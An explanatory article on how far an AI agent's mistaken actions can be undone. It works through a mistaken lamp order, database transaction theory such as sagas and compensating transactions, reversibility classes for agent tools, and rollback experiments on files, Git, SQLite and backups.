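# How the spread of an AI agent's actions limits what can be undone

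## What does it mean to undo an agent's action?

An AI agent is a system that uses tools to take actions such as editing files, sending messages, placing orders and making payments. A large language model usually chooses each step. An action's effects are whatever it changes outside the agent's own memory. Agents make mistakes, and users may expect to undo them the way they undo an edit in a word processor. Whether they can depends on what the action changed and on who or what has used the change since. A dependent is any program, other agent, company or customer that has used the result, and a mistake generally becomes harder to undo as its dependents multiply.

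Agents that can email and buy reached the mass market in the autumn of 2026. Meta launched its personal agent, Muse, on 8 September, and six weeks later more than 10 million people in the United States and Canada had set one up. A quarter of them use it daily, mostly to shop, and the average purchase is over $200, according to Osmonbekov (2026), in *Mark Zuckerberg says over 10 million people used Meta's Muse*. Meta has since launched Muse in Britain (Hutchinson, 2026, *Meta expands Muse to the U.K*). OpenAI's rival agents, Dots, can browse, send email and make purchases through whatever accounts a user connects. On 2 December OpenAI opened them to subscribers who pay $20 a month; the cheapest personal plan with Dots had previously cost $100 (Forlini, 2026, *OpenAI ramps up fight with Meta Muse*). OpenAI's *Bringing dots to more people in ChatGPT* also lists two business plans and says that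 ChatGPT Enterprise has Dots switched on by default. In the United States a Dot can pay through ChatGPT Wallet, but the user must approve every purchase (Keverenge, 2026, *OpenAI brings its always-on Dots AI agents to ChatGPT Plus users worldwide*). This approval step stops a mistaken order only if the user notices the mistake.

### One order, followed for a month

Suppose a shop's purchasing agent means to order 100 desk lamps at $20 each but orders 1,000. The shop's stock record then shows 1,000 incoming lamps. A payment of $20,000 instead of $2,000 is on its way to the supplier, the shop's counterparty (the other side of the trade). The agent emails all 300 customers on the waiting list, instead of only the first 100, to promise them a lamp next week. The supplier's warehouse starts preparing the shipment.

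If the owner notices within a minute, most of this is easy to reverse. The shop can restore the old stock figure, and if no program has read the new one, the error there has no further effect. The payment is probably still pending, so the shop can cancel it. The warehouse hasn't packed anything yet. The emails are the only part the shop can't take back, because they are in 300 inboxes it doesn't control, although few people have opened them yet.

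A day later, the shop's reordering program has read the stock record and, because it shows plenty of lamps, cancelled an order for a similar model from a second supplier. Correcting the figure does not restore that order. The first supplier may have received the $20,000 by now, and if so, the shop needs the supplier's cooperation to recover it. The lorry is on the road and can turn round, but someone will have to pay for the trip. Most of the customers have read their email, and a few have turned down a lamp elsewhere because of it.

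After a month the shop has sold 350 lamps and has 650 in a storeroom. The supplier has spent the money and offers to take back unopened boxes at 70 percent of the price. The second supplier has sold the last of the similar model to somebody else. A full reversal would now mean recovering lamps from 350 customers, most of whom are content with them, so it would cause new harm even if the shop could do it.

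### Restoration, compensation and apology

Resetting an unread stock record is restoration, because it returns the affected state to exactly what it was before the shop's action. A refund from the supplier is compensation, a new action that offsets the earlier one without erasing it. The bank statement still shows the payment and the refund, and perhaps a transfer fee that the shop doesn't get back. The two entries and any fee are residue, the part of a mistake that remains after the repair.

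An apology email to the customers restores nothing, and it is unclear whether it compensates them. *Task-State Governance* (2026), a proposal for software that supervises agents working across several applications, counts a cancellation message after a mistaken notification as compensation. Zhai, Li and Wang (2026), in *Revisable by Design*, say the same of a correction sent after an email. That seems right for a customer who reads the correction before acting on the promise. But a customer who has already turned down another lamp gets only an explanation, and to offset the loss the shop would have to find that customer a lamp or pay for one.

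Much confusion about undo comes from considering the command and ignoring its effects. Software often offers rollback, which returns a system to an earlier saved state. But rolling back the shop's database does not bring back the lorry that is already on the road. *When Agents Act Unwatched* (2026) similarly notes that reverting a local file does not retract a software release, and cancelling a tool call does not remove data that someone has copied.

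The same gap exists between an agent's memory and the world. Zhai and colleagues divide an agent's state into its context, which its operator can always cut back to an earlier step, and the state of the world, which the operator can only partly reverse. If the operator cuts the context back to just before the lamp order, the agent has no record of the order but the supplier still does, so the agent might well order the lamps again.

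Zhai and colleagues also prove that once an agent has taken an action that can only be compensated for, and that action conflicts with what the user now wants, no algorithm can avoid the need to compensate. The result follows almost directly from their definitions, but it is useful in practice. A more capable model may make fewer mistakes, but it is no better able to recall a delivered email. Reducing the repair needed depends on the tools and the order of work, such as using a supplier's website that accepts cancellations or leaving the payment until last.

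### The recovery window and the correction time

Two lengths of time decide whether a repair succeeds. The recovery window runs from the action until correction to a stated standard is no longer feasible. The correction time runs from the action until its correction is complete, and it has four parts:

correction time = noticing + diagnosing + authorising + carrying out

The repair works if the correction time is shorter than the recovery window. People tend to think only of the last part of the correction time, the repair itself. In the lamp case, cancelling the order might take ten minutes. But if the bookkeeper sees the $20,000 the next morning, spends an hour tracing it to the agent, and then waits until the afternoon for the owner to approve a cancellation, the correction time is more than a day and the lorry has already left.

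The words "to a stated standard" matter because the window for undoing the lamp order depends on the standard. If everything must return to its former state, the window closes within seconds, when the emails arrive. If the shop must get all its money back, the window probably lasts until the supplier dispatches the goods. If the owner would accept a loss of up to $5,000, the window is still open after a month, because returning 650 lamps at a loss of $6 each costs $3,900. Loosening the standard never shortens the window. When a standard covers several effects, the window closes as soon as any one of them can no longer be undone to that standard.

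Even an "exact" restoration requires a definition of what must match. In *Can You Undo It?*, a study of which agent actions people can reverse, Waghmare and Sufi (2026) counted a test database as restored when its tables and rows matched the originals, regardless of how the file was arranged on disk. They treat the survival of other people's later work as a separate condition, because a rollback can restore the starting state perfectly and destroy that work in the process.

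### Five classes of reversibility

Waghmare and Sufi sort agents' actions into five classes, R0 to R4, so that an operator can decide in advance which ones an agent may take alone. The table gives their criteria and suggested policies, with an example of each class from the lamp order.

| Class | What recovery requires | Suggested policy | In the lamp order |
|---|---|---|---|
| R0, no effect | Nothing, since nothing outside has changed | Act | Looking up the stock level |
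| R1, restorable | A record of the prior state, which the actor can write back and whose replacement no outsider has observed | Act, then notify | Changing the stock record, before anyone uses it |
| R2, compensable | A known further action that reaches an accepted equivalent at a bounded, knowable cost | Ask, or stay within an agreed budget | A payment that the shop can cancel for a fixed fee |
| R3, hard to recover | A human, an outside process or unbounded effort; the class also takes in changes to access, credentials, availability and physical things | Ask every time | Sending the lorry |
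| R4, irreversible | No recovery exists: a disclosure, destruction beyond repair, or another consequence that nobody can recall or compensate | Never act alone | Emailing the customers |

A class describes a call that succeeds as requested. The lamp order fits this description because no tool malfunctioned and the supplier received the order the agent placed. If a call has several effects, the worst one sets its class. A single "place order" tool that also emails the customers is therefore R4, even though its change to the stock record would be R1 on its own. The classifier also assigns R4 to any tool it does not recognise.

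Exact restoration, the standard for R1, has three requirements. Someone must have recorded the prior state in full, in a version history or in a copy made before the action. The actor must already have the authority to write that state back without another person's help. And no outsider can have seen, received or acted on the changed state. An audit log can meet the first requirement without meeting the other two. For instance, the shop knows that the supplier's order book had no entry for 1,000 lamps that morning, but the shop has no authority to edit it.

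It is hard to say how many real tools meet all three. Waghmare and Sufi labelled 536 tools from 20 servers that use the Model Context Protocol, a common standard for connecting agents to outside software. They put 333 in R0. Of the 203 that change something, they put 31 in R1 and 115 in R4. These are draft labels made with AI assistance, and they count tools on a list, so they don't show how often agents take irreversible actions. Sufi then reviewed 150 of the tools, including all 31 from R1, and only two of the 150 were rated R1 in the end. Sufi approved most of those ratings in batches after an AI had proposed them, so the review is weak evidence about any particular tool. But some of the disagreement was about whether outsiders might observe a change and who could perform the recovery, which suggests that it is easier to label a tool R1 than to justify the label.

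The disagreement over email is deeper. Waghmare and Sufi place the deliberate sending of content to outsiders in R4, even where the sender can delete the stored message. Zhai and colleagues use four classes adapted from sagas (long database transactions split into steps, each with a compensating step) and list a sent email as compensable. The two papers apply different standards of success. Nobody can make a reader forget an email, but a correction may still leave the user with an acceptable result. Both statements are true for the 300 lamp customers, so an owner has to choose between the standards before deciding whether the agent may write to them unsupervised.

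### How an action moves from one class to another

Before an action, an operator can check whether a record exists and whether the agent has the authority to restore it, though the backup may later expire or someone may withdraw the permission. The operator can't check in advance whether outsiders will use the result, because that use begins only after the action and depends on what other people and programs do. The operator often can't see it happen either. Because outsiders can start using the result at any point after the action, whether the action can be undone depends on when someone tries to undo it.

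The stock record passes through three classes in a month, although the agent does nothing further. In the first minute, it is restorable. By the next day, the reordering program has cancelled the order with the second supplier, so resetting the figure is no longer enough. The shop can compensate by placing the order again, perhaps at a higher price. By the end of the month, the second supplier has sold those lamps to another buyer and has no more, so the cancellation is irreversible. The payment goes through a similar change at finality, the point after which the payment system's rules no longer allow anyone to revoke it.

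Zhai and colleagues call an action *a* reversible if it has an inverse *a*⁻¹ such that doing *a* and then *a*⁻¹ leaves the world unchanged. One of their examples is creating a file and then deleting it. This definition covers the case in which the inverse comes straight after the action. If a dependent does something, *b*, in between, the sequence becomes *a*, *b*, *a*⁻¹. The shop wants to end up where it would have been if the agent had not made its mistake, and the inverse achieves that only if *b* neither relied on *a* nor suffers from its removal. In the lamp case, the reordering program cancelled an order because of the false figure, so the inverse fails to put the shop in that position.

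Waghmare and Sufi's labels do not change in this way by themselves. An operator assigns them before the call, for a declared setting, although a tool's record can include an undo window. An R1 label is therefore best read as a claim about the moments after the action, and it needs a time limit. That limit may be getting shorter. Osmonbekov reports that Meta is working with Shopify and Walmart on a protocol that would let a customer's agent deal directly with a shop's agent. If such protocols catch on, more dependents will be software, which can act on a wrong figure in seconds, where a person might take hours.

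### Actions that are irreversible at once

Some actions are permanent even if nothing depends on their results. If the purchasing agent deletes the only copy of the shop's customer list, the list is gone, whether or not anyone had planned to use it. The recovery window has zero length, so noticing the error sooner doesn't help. With the stock record, by contrast, noticing the error sooner reduces the chance that another program has already read the wrong figure.

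Preparation helps against immediate loss. Waghmare and Sufi allow an operator to lower an action's class to R1 if the system saves the prior state and confirms the saved copy before the action runs. In their file tests, the edit did not go ahead when no saved copy was available. With a saved copy of the customer list, deleting the list would be a brief inconvenience. The copy would not undo a payment or a sent email, and their rules forbid using a saved file to justify either.

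It may be hard to tell from a command's name whether its effects can be undone. Waghmare and Sufi typed drafts into web pages, closed the tabs and tried to recover the text. In the versions they tested, reopening the tab restored unsaved text in a plain text box in Chromium and Firefox, but not in Safari. Unsaved text in a rich editor, which allows formatting, was lost in all three browsers. For an agent halfway through a long form, closing the tab can be harmless or can permanently erase what it has typed, depending on the browser and how the page's author built the text box.

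## What happens when other transactions have already used a mistaken result?

Database designers faced this problem decades before anyone gave a language model tools, because many programs read and write the same records at once. They group reads and writes into transactions, each of which the database carries out as a whole or not at all. A transfer between two bank accounts, for instance, has to take money from one and add it to the other, since doing only half would lose or create money. The database makes all of a transaction's changes permanent when it commits and removes them all when it aborts. Aborts are routine. In *The Transaction Concept* (1981), the database researcher Jim Gray estimated that even with perfect hardware and software, at least one transaction in 100 would fail because someone had entered the wrong data or lacked authorisation.

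An abort does no harm if nothing has read the transaction's changes. The trouble starts when something has.

### A schedule with a dirty read

Suppose a savings account holds $1,000. A transaction called Credit adds $100 to it by mistake. Before Credit commits, a transaction called Interest reads the balance and records the 5% interest the bank owes.

| Step | Credit | Interest | Balance | Interest owed |
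|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Writes $1,100 | | $1,100 | |
| 2 | | Reads $1,100 | $1,100 | |
| 3 | | Writes $55 | $1,100 | $55 |
| 4 | | Commits | $1,100 | $55 |
| 5 | Aborts | | $1,000 | $55 |

The account is back at $1,000, so the bank owes $50 in interest, but the database has permanently recorded $55. The Interest transaction made a dirty read, meaning it read a value written by a transaction that had not yet committed.

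Database researchers write the order of events, or schedule, in shorthand: *w* for write, *r* for read, *c* for commit, *a* for abort, and a number for each transaction. Without the record of the interest, the schedule above is

w₁(x) r₂(x) c₂ a₁

*Transactional Information Systems* (Weikum and Vossen, 2002) gives this schedule as one that a database must not allow, although it passes a common test called serialisability. The test checks whether the transactions had the same effect as if they had run one at a time. It does not cover what happens to transactions that have read a value when the transaction that wrote it aborts.

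A schedule is recoverable if each transaction commits only after every transaction whose results it has read. The schedule above fails because Interest commits at step 4 while Credit is still open. If the database had made Interest wait, it could have aborted Interest along with Credit and run it again on the correct balance. But other transactions may have read the $55 while Interest waited, and the database would then have to abort those too, which is called a cascading abort. If three transactions read each uncommitted result, one abort forces 3 more, then 9, then 27.

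Databases can prevent the cascade by letting transactions read only committed values. Interest would then wait at step 2 and eventually read $1,000. A strict schedule also forbids overwriting an uncommitted value. To show why, Weikum and Vossen use a record that holds 1. One transaction changes it to 2, another changes it to 3 and commits, and then the first aborts. If the database restores the 1, it wipes out a committed change. Weikum and Vossen consider strictness the most practical of the rules they compare. Databases commonly enforce it with locks. A transaction locks each record it uses, and other transactions have to wait to change the record or to read a change to it.

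The alternative to hiding results is to track which transactions have used them. Gray describes a design by Davies and Bjork that kept every value a record had held, along with the chain of transactions that depended on it. When someone found an error, a compensating transaction could correct the value and pass the correction to each dependent transaction. The bookkeeping discouraged most people who looked at the design, and Graham Wood at the University of Newcastle showed that the dependency information grows exponentially. Hiding results makes this record unnecessary because no other transaction can use a hidden result.

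### Why long tasks cannot keep their results hidden

Locks cause little delay when transactions are short. According to Gray, the largest airlines and banks in 1981 had about 10,000 terminals but only about 100 active transactions at any moment, each lasting a second or two. Roughly one transaction in 1,000 had to wait for another. But if a booking took a week to complete and kept its records locked throughout, other customers who needed those records would have to wait until it finished.

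Long tasks also cause more deadlocks. In a deadlock, two transactions each wait for a record that the other has locked, and neither can continue until the database aborts one of them. Gray estimated that deadlocks rise with the square of the number of transactions running at once and with the fourth power of their size. Ten times as many simultaneous transactions would produce 100 times as many deadlocks. If each transaction were also twice as large, there would be 1,600 times as many, and each abort would discard more work.

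Some tasks can't hide their results because the steps happen in other people's systems. Gray's example is a travel agent who books flights, a car and a hotel room for a customer. The airline, the rental firm and the hotel each treat their booking as a complete transaction and commit it immediately. If the customer cancels the trip, the travel agent can't abort the airline's transaction, so they have to run a new one that cancels the reservation. An AI agent that books a trip is in the same position.

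The same rule applies inside a single database once a transaction has committed. Gray writes that if an employer has underpaid someone, the remedy is another transaction that pays the missing sum. The practice is older than computers. Bookkeepers leave a wrong entry in place, annotate it, and add another that offsets it. For longer tasks, Gray proposed that each completed step return the name and details of the transaction that would reverse it, and that the system keep these in a log the user can read. If no automatic reversal is possible, the compensating transaction might just send a person the message "Help, I can't handle this".

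### Sagas

Garcia-Molina and Salem (1987), in *SAGAS*, built a model of long transactions on compensation of this kind. Zhai and colleagues' classes for agents' actions descend from it. A saga splits a long transaction into a sequence of ordinary ones, T₁, T₂, …, Tₙ. Each commits and releases its locks as soon as it finishes, so that other work can run between the steps. Each step that the saga might have to reverse has a compensating transaction: C₁ for T₁, C₂ for T₂ and so on. The database guarantees that one of these two sequences runs:

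T₁, T₂, …, Tₙ

T₁, …, Tⱼ, Cⱼ, …, C₁

The upper sequence is a saga that succeeds, and the lower one is a saga that stops after step *j* and compensates for the steps it completed. The compensating transactions run in reverse order because later steps may rely on earlier ones. For example, suppose a company's saga books five seats on a flight and then five hotel rooms, but no meeting room is free. The saga cancels the hotel rooms first and then the seats.

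The guarantee holds only if the compensation finishes. The database therefore must not permanently abort a compensating transaction, and must resume or rerun it after a crash. The database can ensure this for changes to its own records, but not for a booking that a hotel refuses to cancel.

A more serious limit is that other transactions may read the result of Tᵢ before Cᵢ runs. This is possible because, as *ACTA* (Chrysanthis and Ramamritham, 1992) explains, a saga's steps can commit before the saga does and can interleave in any way with the steps of other sagas. When Cᵢ runs, nobody notifies or aborts the transactions that read the result.

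Suppose the flight has 100 seats and 95 were taken before the company booked its five. An hour later, a family asks for three seats and the airline's system turns them away. Then the company's saga fails and releases the five seats. The saga has ended as the guarantee requires, but the flight may leave with those seats empty because nobody has told the family that they became available.

A database could apply stricter rules to transactions that depend on others. Chrysanthis and Ramamritham define an abort dependency, under which one transaction must abort if another does, and a weaker version that applies only if the dependent transaction has not yet committed. The weaker rule would limit the spread of a mistake by stopping work still in progress. It would not help the family, because the airline's system had already completed the rejection.

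### When compensation leaves no trace

In *A Formal Approach to Recovery by Compensating Transactions*, Korth, Levy and Silberschatz (1990) tried to define correct compensation for a transaction whose result other transactions have already used. They wanted to undo the transaction without a cascading abort, and their model covers everything from ordinary undo to compensation written for a specific application.

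T denotes the mistaken transaction, CT its compensation and dep(T) the set of transactions that depend on T. A transaction belongs to dep(T) if it read a value that T had changed, unless T had already aborted or a later change had replaced the value. In the airline example, T is the company's booking and dep(T) contains the family's request, which read the number of seats taken.

A compensation must meet the basic condition that Zhai and colleagues set for a reversible action, which is that T followed immediately by CT leaves everything as it was. In *Compensation methods to support generic graph editing*, Even and Spelt used a theorem prover, a program that checks logical proofs, to verify this condition for the code of a document editor. Their examples show how easily a programmer can get it wrong. In one, an operation adds a link to a set that may already contain it. If it does, the operation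 changes nothing, and a compensation that simply removes the link will delete something the operation never added. An agent can make the same error with a mailing list, by "undoing" the addition of a customer who was already on it. To prevent this, the original action has to record whether it changed anything.

It is harder to say what should happen when dependents have run between T and CT. The theory compares the actual history with a hypothetical one in which only the dependents ran. Let S be the state at the start, X the actual history and Y a possible history of the dependents alone. The compensation is exact if, for some such Y,

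X(S) = Y(S)

The equation puts into symbols what the shop wanted after the lamp order.

A compensating transaction, CT, is meant to undo a mistaken transaction, T, and leave only the work of T's dependents, the transactions that used its result. Whether it succeeds depends largely on commutativity. Two operations commute if their order does not affect the result. If CT commutes with everything the dependents did, we can imagine moving it back past each of their operations until it comes right after T. CT then cancels T, and only the dependents' work remains.

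### Five dollars of residue

Suppose that in the savings account example, Credit commits before anyone notices the mistake. The balance is $1,100. The bank pays 5% interest, which brings it to $1,155. A clerk then removes the mistaken $100, leaving $1,055. Without the mistake, the account would hold $1,050, so there is a residue of $5 even though removing $100 is the exact inverse of adding it.

The reason is that subtraction does not commute with multiplication. For any balance *b*,

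interest first, then removal: 1.05*b* − 100

removal first, then interest: 1.05(*b* − 100) = 1.05*b* − 105

The results differ by $5, which is the residue. If the customer had only deposited $50 in the meantime, there would have been no residue, because additions and subtractions commute. Gray pointed out that a database can use this by logging the change, +100, instead of the balances before and after it. Subtracting 100 then undoes the change and keeps the customer's deposit, while restoring the old balance would erase it. He added that nobody knew how far this method could be generalised.

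The longer the bank waits to correct the mistake, the more excess money remains in the account. If it pays 5% interest a year and eventually removes only the original $100, the excess after *n* years is $100 × (1.05ⁿ − 1), or $10.25 after two years and $62.89 after ten.

The bank can avoid this with a compensation that checks the log. It removes $100 if no interest has been added and $105 if one year's interest has. The same approach works for other derived figures. Suppose a shop has placed orders for 100, 120 and 140 lamps, an average of 120. An agent then mistakenly orders 1,000, which raises the reported average to 340. The compensation can delete the order and correct the average: (4 × 340 − 1,000) ÷ 3 = 120. But whoever writes the compensation has to know that an average was calculated, and how. And correcting the average doesn't help if a manager has already relied on the wrong one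 to rent a bigger storeroom.

When an exact result is impossible, the theory allows a weaker one, in which the designer chooses a relation that must hold between the corrected state and the state without the mistake. A bank might require the two balances to be within $10 of each other, so $1,055 would be acceptable. An airline might require only that it never sells more seats than it has. This relation has the same role as the "stated standard" in the definition of the recovery window. The survey *Recovery within Long Running Transactions* finds many competing formal accounts of compensation and no accepted standard theory.

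### Dependents that make decisions

In the airline example, the flight ends with 95 seats taken, but it would have had 98 without the company's booking. Bookings only add to the number of seats taken and cancellations only subtract from it, so the two would cancel out if the airline's program did nothing else. But the program also rejects a request when there isn't enough room. The company's booking caused it to reject a request it would otherwise have accepted, and subtracting five seats afterwards does not reverse that rejection.

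So the compensation has to commute with the dependent's whole program, including the choices the program would have made on different data, and not only with the operations the dependent happened to carry out. Here it doesn't, because the family would have got their seats if the cancellation had come before their request. The airline can still call the outcome correct by its own standard, since it never oversold the flight, but the family would probably use a different standard.

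This matters for AI agents because their work consists mostly of decisions. An agent that reads a false figure may drop a task or write to different people. Someone who looks only at the corrected database might miss these effects and conclude that the repair was complete.

### Leaving the pivot until late

Database researchers later sorted the steps of a saga by what the system can do if something fails. A compensatable step has a compensating transaction. A retriable step will eventually succeed if the system keeps repeating it. A pivot has neither property, so it may fail, and nothing can reverse it once it has committed. The safe order is to complete the compensatable steps, then the pivot, then the retriable steps. If anything fails before or at the pivot, the saga can back out completely. After the pivot, it can't back out, but the remaining steps are all certain to succeed eventually.

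For the lamp order, the shop's agent would first set aside money in the budget and place a cancellable order with the supplier. It would then make the payment, which is the pivot if the shop can't revoke it. Last, it would update the stock record and email the customers. An email can't be undone, but the shop can keep trying to send it, so it belongs after the payment. The agent in the lamp story sent its emails while the payment was still pending. If the bank had refused the payment, the shop might not have been able to keep its promise to 300 customers.

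A saga with two pivots has no safe order for its steps. If the later pivot fails, the system can't reverse the earlier one and may be unable to finish. A travel agent who has to buy a non-refundable flight and a non-refundable concert ticket has this problem, and the best remedy is probably to find a refundable version of one of them.

All of this protects against steps that fail, but an agent's mistaken steps usually complete without an error. If the agent orders 1,000 lamps instead of 100, the supplier accepts the order and every later step goes through. A late pivot then helps only by lengthening the recovery window, and only if someone checks the order before the agent pays.

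### Actions outside the computer

Gray divided the actions in a transaction by what an abort requires. Some, such as writing to a temporary file, don't need to be undone. Ordinary database changes are "protected", so the system can and must undo them. "Real" actions, such as operating cash dispensers or aeroplane wings, can't be undone. Even and Spelt similarly exclude input and output from compensation because these involve an outside environment.

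Under Gray's rule for real actions, the system writes each action on a list and carries out the list only when the transaction commits. If the transaction aborts, the system discards the list and none of the actions are carried out. Each action has a number, so that if a crash causes the system to issue an instruction twice, it can discard the duplicate. Retriable steps in a saga need the same protection, or a retried payment could be made twice.

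Systems that run on several computers face a related difficulty even when nobody has made a mistake. Each computer saves its state from time to time, and after a crash it restarts from the last saved copy and loses whatever it did since. If it sent a message during the lost period, the state of the computer that received it now depends on work that no longer exists, so that computer may have to go back as well, much as in a cascading abort. The computers can return to an earlier state, but a cash dispenser can't take back its notes. The output commit problem is how to ensure, before releasing anything to the outside world, that the system will never need to return to a point before the release.

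The usual solution is to release an output only after saving everything it depends on, including the relevant work of other computers. Suppose a customer withdraws $200 from a cash machine. If the machine pays out before the bank has saved the withdrawal, a crash can leave the customer with the money and an unchanged balance. If the bank saves the withdrawal first, it will still have the record after a crash. The customer waits a little longer for the cash, and the wait grows with the number of computers that have to save their work.

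"Commit" means only that the system will not lose the work, not that the work is correct. A bank can save an agent's request for $2,000 and release the money in the right order even though the user wanted $200. To guard against mistakes as well as crashes, the system has to check the content of an action before releasing it.

### When the dependents share no database

Within one database, software can hide a result until it is final, record which transactions read it, and abort or compensate them. Such software often can't control the people or systems that rely on an agent's actions. The shop can't lock 300 inboxes while it reconsiders the lamp order, and no log records which customers turned down another lamp. As in the saga model, running a compensation doesn't notify or stop anyone who relied on the original action, so the shop has to find and contact the people affected itself.

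The methods that carry over best need no cooperation from outsiders, such as an airline or supplier changing its software. An agent can apply Gray's rule for real actions to email by keeping its messages as drafts until someone has checked the order. When it makes a reservation, it can also save the booking reference, cancellation terms and deadline so that whoever has to cancel knows how.

The formal test of exactness is much harder to apply because it compares what happened with what the dependents would have done without the mistake. When the dependents are 300 customers, nobody can have them make their decisions again. Software dependents are easier in principle, because an operator may have a record of their inputs. But if the dependent is itself an AI agent, a second run on the same inputs may produce different decisions. The definition allows this because it accepts any possible history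 of the dependents alone. The operator then has a range of acceptable end states, rather than the single correct balance a bank clerk has, and may have no practical way to tell whether the repaired state falls within that range.

Many companies will be somewhere in between, with several agents and ordinary programs working on one database and sending their results outside. Such a company can still keep outsiders from depending on a mistaken result by checking it before anything based on it is sent out. In the lamp case, the false stock figure and the reordering program that acted on it both belonged to the shop. If the shop had held back the program's cancellation until someone checked the figure, it could have corrected the stock record and discarded the cancellation. The second supplier would then have had no reason to sell the lamps to anyone else.

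## Why can rolling back files, databases and code destroy later work?

A rollback removes every change made since the copy was saved, including work unrelated to the mistake. Suppose a shop's agent enters a wrong figure at 9:00 and the owner restores the 8:59 copy at noon. This corrects the figure but also erases the sales and orders that other people entered during those three hours.

### Undoing an edit after a colleague has changed the file

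Waghmare and Sufi tested this on four small text files that differed in their character sets and line endings. An agent edited a file, and in some trials a simulated colleague then edited it too. A program then tried to undo the agent's edit using one of three methods, each tested on all four files. Whole-file restoration puts back a copy saved before the agent's edit. Guarded restoration does the same, but only if nobody has changed the file since the agent did. A three-way merge compares the saved copy, the agent's version and the current file, and tries to remove only the agent's changes.

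| Colleague's later edit | Whole-file restoration | Guarded restoration | Three-way merge |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | Restores the original, 4 of 4 | Restores the original, 4 of 4 | Restores the original, 4 of 4 |
| In a separate paragraph | Erases the colleague's edit, 4 of 4 | Leaves the file as it is, 4 of 4 | Removes only the agent's edit, 4 of 4 |
| On the same line | Erases the colleague's edit, 4 of 4 | Leaves the file as it is, 4 of 4 | Leaves the file as it is, 4 of 4 |

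In the 24 trials with a later edit, the program erased the colleague's work 8 times and completed the repair only 4 times. In the other 12, it deferred, which kept the colleague's work but left the agent's mistake in the file. A person then has to sort out the two edits, which adds to the correction time.

A merge compares text but not its meaning. Suppose the agent writes that 1,000 lamps are coming, and a colleague who reads this adds a paragraph about renting a second storeroom. The merge removes the agent's sentence and keeps the colleague's paragraph. This counts as a success under the test, but the file now contains a plan for storing lamps that nobody has ordered.

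### When undo removes the wrong change

Git, a version control system, stores a project's history as a chain of saved changes called commits. In the Git tool that Waghmare and Sufi tested, the documented way to undo a commit is to move the end of the chain back by one. This worked when the agent's commit was the latest. When a contributor had added another commit after it, the same command removed the contributor's commit from the chain and left the agent's in place. The contributor's file was still on disk, so the work was recoverable if someone noticed. With a guard that allowed the undo only if the agent's commit was still the latest, the undo was blocked and the contributor's commit survived.

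The command goes wrong because it targets whichever commit is last, and that changes as soon as somebody adds another. Undoing a commit can also fail to restore part of the earlier state. When the agent committed partway through merging two branches, undoing the commit restored the files and the branch but not the markers that show a merge is under way.

Data loss is harder to detect in the SQLite case. SQLite is a small database engine that keeps its data in a single file. The agent created a table, another writer added a row to it, and the undo procedure deleted the table along with the new row. The database then matched its original state exactly, so anyone who checked the repair by comparing the database before and after would have missed the loss.

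Changes to existing rows needed a different method. The tool committed each update before it returned, so there was no open transaction for a later rollback command to undo. A conditional update worked, because it restores the old value only if the agent's value is still there. For the lamp order, this would mean changing the number of incoming lamps back to the old figure only if it is still 1,000. The update repaired the agent's row without affecting another writer's change to a different row. If another writer had changed the same row, the update did nothing and the later value survived.

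These experiments show that each kind of loss can happen, but not how often it does. The files and databases were small and synthetic, and Waghmare and Sufi chose the cases to test particular claims about undo. The later writer always finished before the undo began, so the tests don't cover a colleague who saves a file between the guard's check and the program's overwrite. A conditional update in a database avoids that gap because the database checks and writes in one step. The tests also had no outside observers, so even the successful repairs don't account for people who might have acted on the mistake.

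### Where copies of a mistake go

Dozens of programs may read a record in a company's main database, and many of them keep copies. Suppose the shop's agent records 1,000 incoming lamps at 10:00, and the owner corrects the figure to 100 at 10:05.

A replica is a second database that copies every change made to the main one, often within seconds, so that the shop can keep working if the main one fails. It is a poor backup because it copies the mistake too. It then copies the correction, so both databases are right soon after 10:05.

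A cache is a temporary copy that a program keeps to avoid reading the database again. If the shop's website caches the figure at 10:04 and keeps it for an hour, customers will see 1,000 lamps until 11:04, 59 minutes after the correction, unless someone clears the cache.

An event stream is a running log of changes that other programs subscribe to. By 10:01, "1,000 lamps ordered" may have reached the programs that plan storage and forecast cash. Companies usually add to such a log without editing it, so they correct a mistake by adding another event, such as "900 lamps cancelled". If the owner restores the database from a backup instead, the stream doesn't change, and the subscribing programs keep using the figure of 1,000.

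A derived table holds results a program has calculated from other records. If a job at 10:03 totals the stock the shop expects this month, the total includes $20,000 of lamps instead of $2,000. Correcting the order doesn't change the total, so the job has to run again, and so does anything that used the total. The sequence of repairs also matters, because if the job runs again at 10:10 but takes its figure from the uncorrected cache, it will produce the same wrong total.

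Published software spreads further, because its copies are on other people's computers. A coding agent might publish a faulty package on npm, a public registry of JavaScript code. Before 2020, several thousand mirrors copied every public package within two to three seconds, according to npm's *Oh no! I accidentally published private data to the public registry!* It advised people who had published a password to treat the password as permanently public and change it.

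Under its current policy, npm lets a publisher remove a new package for 72 hours, as long as no other package in the registry depends on it. After that, the publisher can remove it only if it still has no dependents, had fewer than 300 downloads in the past week and has a single owner. A publisher can therefore lose this option within minutes if somebody else publishes a package that uses the faulty one. Even after a removal, nobody can reuse the same name and version number, so the publisher can't replace the faulty copy with a corrected one under that version. A publisher who can no longer remove the package can still mark it as deprecated, which warns people against using it but leaves it available.

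The Python registry, PyPI, has given publishers more freedom. According to one participant in the discussion of *PEP 763*, a proposal to restrict deletions, a publisher can either delete a release's files at once or "yank" the release, which hides it from listings but keeps the files available. *PEP 763* would have limited most deletions to the first 72 hours. Its sponsors withdrew it on 22 September 2025 because, according to the withdrawal notice, this kind of proposal was not necessarily the right way to change the registry's policy. Unrestricted deletion makes it easier to retract a bad release, but it can also break every program that needs the release. Under either policy, copies that people have already installed remain installed.

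### Why backups run out

A backup helps only if it was made before the mistake and still exists. Every later backup contains the mistake. Systems delete old backups to save space, so eventually only backups with the mistake remain.

The storage system in *Undo for Operators* (Brown and Patterson, 2003) could hold 31 snapshots, which are saved copies of its entire state. Brown and Patterson's software took one as often as every ten minutes and thinned out the older ones, so the set reached back as far as a month. Up to 20 snapshots came from the past day, which left about 11 for the rest of the month. Someone who discovered an error after three weeks might have to use a snapshot from several days before the error, and simply restoring it would lose the work from those days as well as from the three weeks since.

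A company can pay for more storage and keep its backups longer. It also has to keep them where the agent can't damage them, because extra backups don't help if the same failure can reach them all. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (Jarmak, 2026) discusses a database incident in which the same failure could reach both the main data and the recovery data.

### Rewind, repair and replay

To keep the later work, a system has to remove the mistake and then redo what came after it. Brown and Patterson built an email server that could do this. They designed it for human operators, whose errors cause roughly 20% to 50% of outages according to the studies they cite, but the method doesn't depend on who made the mistake.

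Suppose an operator misconfigures a spam filter, and it discards legitimate mail for a day. The operator rewinds the entire server to a point before the change, repairs the filter, and then has the system replay everything users and senders have done since. This time the legitimate mail passes through the corrected filter and reaches users' inboxes. Restoring an ordinary backup would have fixed the filter but lost the day's mail.

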